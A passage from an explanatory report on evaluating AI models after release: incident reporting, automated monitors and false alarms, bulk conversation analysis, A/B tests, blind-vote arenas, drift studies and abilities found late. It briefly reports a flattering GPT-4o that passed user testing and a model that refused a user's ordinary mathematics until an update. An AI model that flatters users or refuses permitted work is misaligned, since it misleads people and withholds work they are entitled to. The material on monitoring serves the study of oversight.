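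Official guidance asks companies to prepare for this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends a plan for monitoring deployed systems, collecting users' reports and responding to incidents. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) sets deadlines for developers that have signed it, who should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Such a deadline speeds up disclosure but not discovery, so if it had covered the Medicare case, the five days would have started in August.

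### Ways of monitoring a model in use

Automated monitors can reveal failures sooner. OpenAI runs one on all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, although it says this takes significant computing power. Rare failures are hard for any monitor to detect usefully, because false alarms can far outnumber them. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one of every 100,000 tasks, and a monitor catches 90% of these cases but also flags one innocent task in 1,000. In a million tasks, it would catch nine real failures and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so staff would have to check more than 100 flags for each real failure.

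Developers can also study conversations in bulk without reading individual ones. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions only of groups large enough to hide any one person. This can reveal uses that nobody planned for. After the GPT-4o episode, for example, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its work. Bulk analysis is less suited to finding rare failures. A million conversations would contain only about ten examples of a one-in-100,000 failure, and a rule that hides small groups would probably hide them.

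An A/B test on live traffic is the best way to find out whether a new model fails more often than the old one, because chance alone decides which model each user gets. The test needs a lot of traffic when failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one failure in 100,000 conversations to two, a developer would need about 2.4 million conversations with each model. A company with a billion users can easily get that many, but almost no one else can. The developer also has to recognise each failure when it happens. A test that lasts a few days can't detect harm that builds up over months.

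Outsiders can compare models in blind-vote arenas, such as LMArena. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, where

chance of winning a vote = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating gap / 400))

A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes, and reliably detecting an advantage that small takes around 2,400 votes between the two models.

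Hiding the names removes the effect of a company's reputation, which could have influenced Every's reviewers. But voters reward whatever pleases them at first sight, which is also how the flattering GPT-4o passed its A/B test. How much this matters depends on the task. In Artificial Analysis' AA-3D, people vote between 3D works that models made from the same prompt. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first at launch, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Sol. Voters can judge the look of a 3D scene in seconds, but it takes much longer to find out whether medical or legal advice was good.

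### When a model changes under the same name

Even a careful evaluation can become outdated because developers update models without renaming them. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year. One user of GPT-6.2 Astra told thezvi that the model had refused to do some of his mathematics at first, then worked well after an update.

A tester can detect such changes, known as drift, by asking the same questions at regular intervals. OpenAI set up a public page for this in 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. The page shows how often the company's models invent facts or produce harmful content, and OpenAI said it would keep sharing results after launch.

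Studies of drift, meaning changes in a model's behavior after release, can easily mislead. In the best-known one, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy in identifying whether numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of programs GPT-4 wrote that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took these results as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

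The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the change in the model's behaviour didn't show a change in its ability. Every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the March version appeared much better, though neither was doing the mathematics properly. The June version had also started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running directly even when it was correct.

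Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime and still found a drop in accuracy, from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of it to the June version being less likely to work step by step when asked. That too is a change in behaviour, not necessarily in capability, and a better prompt might have reversed some of it. But a company whose software stopped working in June was affected either way, so a good drift test should keep some prompts exactly as customers use them and also look for the best prompts for the new version.

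Frequent testing also produces false alarms. With a weekly test and the usual 5% significance threshold, a model that never changes would appear to have changed two or three times a year.

The software around the model can change too. Search Engine Journal reports that, starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's developer interface discards the model's earlier reasoning if an application edits the previous conversation. An application that routinely edits old messages could therefore get worse answers, and its owner might blame the model.

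### Strengths found late

Besides the gains from better tools, people also discover abilities that launch tests missed. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored only slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis' index. Yet one user told thezvi that Neon had solved the hardest problems he could find, which no other model, including Fable 5.2, had done. Another recommended asking it to criticise programs written with Claude Opus. There were few such reports, and Google employees had promoted many of them.

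Two models that make different mistakes can solve more problems together than either can alone. A model with ordinary scores can therefore be valuable as a second reader. An index could easily miss this strength, and a benchmark that tests one model at a time can't measure it.

Fable 5.2 turned out to be good at identifying who wrote a piece of text. thezvi reports that when the model gave its guess a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. A tester who counted only confident answers would have missed much of this ability. The figure would be more impressive for obscure writers than for famous ones, whose work appears often in the training data. If Fable can do this for ordinary people, its release made anyone who had posted anonymously easier to identify before anybody had thought to test for the ability.
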